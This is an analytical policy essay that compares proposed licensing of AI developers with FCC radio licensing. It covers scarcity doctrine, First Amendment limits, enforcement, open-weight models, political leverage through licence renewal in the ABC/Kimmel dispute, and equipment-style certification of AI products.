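Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, argued in a February 2024 article for Brookings that his experience there counted against licensing AI developers. The FCC manages more than three million licences to use radio frequencies. Wheeler argued that these licences had enriched the companies that held them by protecting them from competition, and that the companies had turned their economic power into political power. He added that the licences had given the FCC little control over conduct. Officials once expected broadcasters to offer diverse voices and fair coverage, but the industry gradually persuaded the government to weaken or drop these expectations.

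People also broadcast without licences. While Wheeler chaired the FCC, it closed a pirate station that was just a laptop connected to an off-the-shelf transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. He thought licensing AI would also lead to "pirate AI", because anyone can download an open model, alter it and run it without asking a licensor. He quoted a claim in a leaked Google email that AI experiments which once required a major research organisation now required one person, an evening and "a beefy laptop".

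Wheeler's conclusions depend on particular features of radio, and AI shares only some of them.

### Scarcity and the Supreme Court

The comparison with broadcasting fails on scarcity, as Wheeler himself points out for open models. Two stations on one frequency in the same town interfere with each other, so only one can use it, whereas two companies can sell AI models there without either model affecting how the other works. Chips and electricity are scarce, but only in the way that land and wheat are, and developers can buy them. The difference matters in American law because the Supreme Court has relied on scarcity to allow controls on broadcasters that it would not allow on newspapers.

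In *National Broadcasting Co. v. U. S.* (1943), a Supreme Court case about radio networks, Justice Frankfurter wrote that radio "inherently is not available to all". He reasoned that since the government has to refuse some applicants a license, a refusal does not in itself violate their freedom of speech. But he added that the case would have been "wholly different" if Congress had let the FCC choose applicants by their political, economic or social views.

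The Supreme Court took this reasoning further in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* in 1969. A Pennsylvania station had broadcast an attack on a writer, Fred Cook, and the FCC told it to give him time to reply. The judges imagined 100 people who want licences when there are only ten frequencies. All 100 may have an equal right to a licence, but only ten can have one. Those ten have no better constitutional claim than the others, so the government may make them share their time with views they would rather not broadcast. The judges did not approve the censorship of particular programmes, and they said an official view dominating the airwaves would raise more serious questions.

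The case for the scarcity doctrine has weakened. ITIF's *Comments to FCC Regarding Statutory Equal Opportunities Requirements* (2026) notes that the FCC said in 1987 that scarcity no longer justified a different standard for broadcasters. Jon Nuechterlein, a former FCC lawyer, reports in the Technology Policy Institute's *Time for Broadcasters to Call the FCC's Bluff* that only about 15 per cent of American households with a television still receive programmes over the air. He thinks the Supreme Court would overrule its old decisions if somebody forced it to reconsider them, but so far nobody has.

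Even if the doctrine survives, it would be hard to extend to AI. If 100 developers meet a safety standard, the government can license all 100, so it cannot claim that it had to turn 90 of them away.

Supporters of AI licensing can reply that safety licences never depended on scarcity. A pilot needs a licence even when no other planes are flying. An AI licensor would refuse a developer because its model might help someone attack a hospital's computers, and that reason would hold even if there were only one applicant. *Red Lion* offers some support for this. The judges said that a government may limit the volume of sound trucks, which are vans with loudspeakers, if the limit is reasonable and the same for everyone. Such a limit protects bystanders even if there is only one truck.

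Safety is a good policy reason for licensing, but the strength of that argument in court would depend on what the licence covers. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that a model's answers are protected speech, and calls it "wacky" to question whether words strung together are speech. If judges agree, they may treat a requirement to get a licence before releasing a model as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before anyone has heard it. American courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional. In a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, prove that a ban was justified and get a prompt ruling from a judge. An AI licence with clear criteria and similar protections might be upheld. Licences for data centres would probably have a better chance, because they have little to do with a model's output.

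### An exclusive channel or mere permission

A broadcasting licence gives its holder a channel that nobody else nearby may use. An AI licence would give only permission. This changes the sum that an applicant does before deciding whether to get a licence. In the earlier examples, a developer took one when its cost, c, was no more than the expected fine, pS, plus the value of the markets and inputs it would otherwise lose, aM. A broadcaster can add the value of a clear channel, V:

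c ≤ V + pS + aM

The value of a clear channel (V) can be large enough to make a broadcaster want a licence even if nobody fines unlicensed stations. But a channel stays clear only while the licensor keeps others off it, so most of that value disappeared when Hoover lost the power to do so in 1926.

For an AI developer, the value of holding a licence (V) is close to zero unless the government adds a benefit, such as the protection from lawsuits that Dean Ball proposed. The small developer that owned its chips and gave its model away would have had to pay $2 million for a licence, but its expected fine for not having one was only $250,000. A benefit worth $1.75 million would have been enough to make it apply. Protection from lawsuits would probably not be worth that much to it, and it is hard to think of another benefit that would be.

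The lack of an exclusive channel also weakens Wheeler's warning about incumbents. When all ten channels in a city are taken, an eleventh broadcaster cannot enter, however rich or careful it is. A safety licence excludes only developers that fail its requirements or cannot afford to meet them, though the cost could still be a serious barrier. If qualifying cost every developer $200 million a year, a company with sales of $20 billion would spend 1 per cent of them, while one with sales of $400 million would spend half. An exemption for small developers would help until they grew. An expensive licence would therefore protect incumbents, as Wheeler warns, but probably less than an exclusive channel protected a broadcaster.

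His complaint about weak control over conduct applies more directly to AI. Revoking a licence is so severe that a regulator can seldom do it. For decades the FCC required stations to cover public issues from several sides, but only one station ever lost its licence under that rule, according to Reason's *FCC Threats Against Jimmy Kimmel Echo a Century of Speech Control*. An AI licensor could hardly shut down a service with millions of users over a late safety report, so it would also need smaller penalties.

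### Who notices a violation

Interference mostly harms other licence holders and their listeners, who notice it at once and complain, as the *Chicago Tribune* did in 1926.

The comparison mostly fails when it comes to complaints, because AI harms are often hidden and many fall on outsiders. If a criminal uses a model to steal a clinic's records, the clinic may not find out for months and may never learn which model was used. Other developers lose nothing directly and might even gain customers. They sometimes find faults in each other's models, as Amazon's researchers did with Anthropic's Fable 5, but a licensor could not rely on that. An AI licensor would therefore need to do much more of its own testing than a radio licensor that can wait for complaints.

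For detection, the comparison with broadcasting holds only after a model is released. The FCC's direction-finding vehicles can trace any station that listeners can hear. A developer that sells a model or publishes its parameters has to let people know where to find it, so an unlicensed release is about as easy to notice as a pirate station. But a model in training, or one that a laboratory uses only internally, has no audience, and regulators can tell from chip purchases and electricity use only that a data centre is busy.

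### Switching off a mistake

When officials switch off a transmitter, the interference stops immediately and the channel is undamaged. A radio licensor can therefore take risks, as the Federal Radio Commission did with its 60-day licences in 1927.

An AI licensor could do something similar with a model that stays on its developer's servers. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 on the day it received the government's letter. Switching off a model doesn't undo the harm it has already done, but it prevents further harm. The comparison fails for published parameters, because a 60-day licence to publish them would in practice be permanent. A licensor could therefore sensibly be lenient with online services and strict with open-weight releases, even if the models were equally capable.

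### Cost and distance

Running a pirate radio station takes little more than a laptop and a transmitter, while a frontier training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Licensing frontier developers is therefore easier than licensing broadcasters was, because so few companies can afford such a run and need to be watched.

The comparison holds for people who modify open models, and Wheeler's worry about them was justified and, if anything, understated. He described open models as smaller and less powerful, like a pirate station with a weak signal, but by 2026 the best of them were only about four months behind the leading models. A pirate station also reaches only one neighbourhood, while thousands of people can run copies of the same model. The name "pirate AI" does not quite fit, because someone who downloads an open model is usually breaking no law. A licensing law would have to prohibit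 this to make anyone a pirate, and it might then turn many people into pirates.

AI is harder to license than broadcasting because it is routinely supplied across borders. An FM signal fades within a few dozen miles, so the station, its listeners and the police are usually in one country. Exceptions include the pirate radio ships off Britain and the Italian stations that interfere with reception in Slovenia. An AI model on a server in one country, however, can serve customers almost anywhere. The comparison therefore fails for direct enforcement, although Britain's method of cutting off a station's suppliers and advertisers could work against some foreign developers.

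### Licence renewal as leverage over speech

Wheeler found licences a poor way to control conduct, yet broadcasters have often changed their programmes to please the officials who renew their licences. Both are true because the penalty is so severe. Officials can rarely justify taking a station away, but its owner would lose so much that even an unlikely threat is worth heeding. If a station is worth $500 million, a 1 per cent chance of losing it is an expected loss of $5 million, which is probably more than a network earns from any one joke that officials dislike.

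Officials have used this leverage almost since licensing began. In 1930 they rejected an application from the *Kansas City American*, a black-owned newspaper, because they thought a station should serve the "general population", according to a historian writing for the Cato Institute. The Washington Examiner's *FDR weaponized the airwaves. Now Trump's FCC is doing it again* (2026) points out that licences in the FCC's early years could last as little as six months, so a station that criticised President Roosevelt would soon need a renewal. President Nixon sent an aide to remind the networks of their legal position, and the aide reported back that "ABC will do anything we want". The FCC mostly left programmes alone from the Reagan years onward, but the legal scholar Stuart Minor Benjamin argues in a 2026 article for Notice & Comment that this restraint was always contingent.

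The restraint ended in President Trump's second term. In September 2025 FCC chairman Brendan Carr objected to a remark by ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel and said the matter could be settled "the easy way or the hard way". ABC suspended Kimmel's show the next day, then brought it back after a public outcry. *The Government Shouldn't License Speech* (Jamison, 2026) recounts that in March 2026 Carr warned stations to "correct course before their license renewals come up" if their coverage of the Iran war was false.

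On 28 April the FCC went further and ordered the eight stations that ABC owns to apply for renewal within 30 days, although their licences were not due to expire until between 2028 and 2031. According to Reason's *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review of ABC's licenses* (2026), the agency had not demanded early renewal in more than half a century. The FCC said it was investigating employment discrimination and that ABC had not answered its questions properly. But the order came a day after Trump publicly criticised another of Kimmel's jokes.

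ABC's parent company, Disney, sued in August, and Judge Loren AliKhan blocked the review on 25 November. CBS News' *Judge temporarily blocks FCC from reviewing ABC's licenses* reports that she found the FCC had probably retaliated against ABC for its speech, and that she cited at least 11 times Trump had urged the agency to take away ABC's licences. The FCC denies retaliating. According to TV Technology's *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Striking Down ABC License Review*, Carr says the agency will appeal and is acting against broadcasters on "dozens of different fronts".

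The FCC's early review of ABC's licenses lasted almost seven months before a judge stopped it, and ABC's lawyer told the court that the network had already changed how it covered politics. One of its talk shows had begun to choose its clips differently, and Kimmel had put an interview with a Democratic Senate candidate on YouTube instead of on television (CBS News, *ABC asks federal judge to block FCC's early license review*). The judge also refused to ban informal threats. It is therefore only partly true that the ruling showed the FCC to be "a paper tiger" when challenged, as Anna Gomez, the commission's only Democrat, said (Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*). ABC could challenge the early review because the FCC had issued a written order, which the White House did not do when it made its request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6.

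An AI licensor could have even more leverage than the FCC. A television licence now lasts up to eight years, while a developer that releases four models a year and needs permission for each would have to apply 32 times in the same period. Delay would also hurt a developer more than a broadcaster. ABC's stations stayed on the air during the review, but a model waiting for a licence earns nothing. ABC needed roughly three months to win its injunction, and a delay that long would use up most of the lead that the best closed models have over open ones. Kimmel could publish his interview on YouTube because nobody needs a licence to post there, but a developer whose model needed a licence wherever it appeared would have no such outlet.

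Officials could also easily check whether a developer had given in, since they could ask the model about the president. China's approval process already tests political answers. The publicly known US interventions of 2026 concerned cyberattacks, and there is no comparable evidence that officials used them to change what models say about politics. A licence based on a hacking test also gives an official less room for a political decision than one based on the "public interest", provided outsiders can see the criteria and someone independent can repeat the test.

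Legislators who want to license AI developers should therefore be wary of vague standards. In 1988 the Supreme Court struck down a city ordinance that gave a mayor broad discretion over permits for newspaper racks. The newspaper could challenge the ordinance before being refused a permit, Nuechterlein explains, because the mayor could always invent a respectable reason for refusing and the paper could never prove the real one. A law that let officials block a model whenever they thought it contrary to the public interest would invite the same challenge.

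Many critics of the FCC would remove its leverage by abolishing the licence. Jamison, like Coase, wants the government to auction broadcasting frequencies. The Cato Institute article proposes selling the frequencies outright, leaving the FCC to register stations and settle disputes over interference. Neither idea helps with AI, because there are no frequencies to sell, and an auction of safety licences would favour the richest applicants over the most careful. Some of the article's smaller reforms would transfer better, such as giving commissioners ten-year terms so that no president could replace them all. Licensing companies for several years at a time, instead of licensing each model, would also give officials fewer chances to apply pressure.

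### Certifying the equipment

The most useful precedent in Wheeler's article is Tickle Me Elmo, a talking doll that had to meet FCC standards because it gave off a weak radio signal. The standards limited the doll's effect on other people's radios but left its design to the manufacturer, and its users did not need a licence.

Certifying radio equipment requires less of a regulator than licensing stations, and a fairly weak authority can do it. To license a station, the FCC has to decide who may broadcast, on which channel and for how long, and it can consider whether the applicant would serve the public. To certify a device, somebody only has to measure its emissions and compare them with a published limit. There is no maximum number of certificates, and the owner's opinions are irrelevant. Private laboratories do most of the testing, and private bodies that the FCC recognises issue the certificates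 for many kinds of transmitter. The FCC enforces the system largely through manufacturers, importers and shops, which are easier to find than the people who use the devices.

Wheeler wants similar standards for AI, and he argues that any rule important enough to be a condition of a licence should also apply to developers without one. A standard for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, might require them to stop when told to and never use a password they haven't been given. A laboratory could test both requirements, and shops and cloud companies could refuse to sell agents without a certificate.

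Engineers can measure a radio signal in an afternoon, and they know how strong it must be to interfere with a neighbour's reception. Nobody has an equivalent measure for general-purpose models, which also keep changing after testing. Certification before sale would also miss models that laboratories use only internally.

Certification is therefore most promising for ordinary AI products with specific, testable faults. It is a weaker replacement for licensing at the frontier, and radio regulators have never relied on it alone. Elmo needed no station licence because its signal was too weak to interfere with reception beyond the next room. A 50,000-watt transmitter must also meet technical standards, and its owner needs a licence before switching it on.
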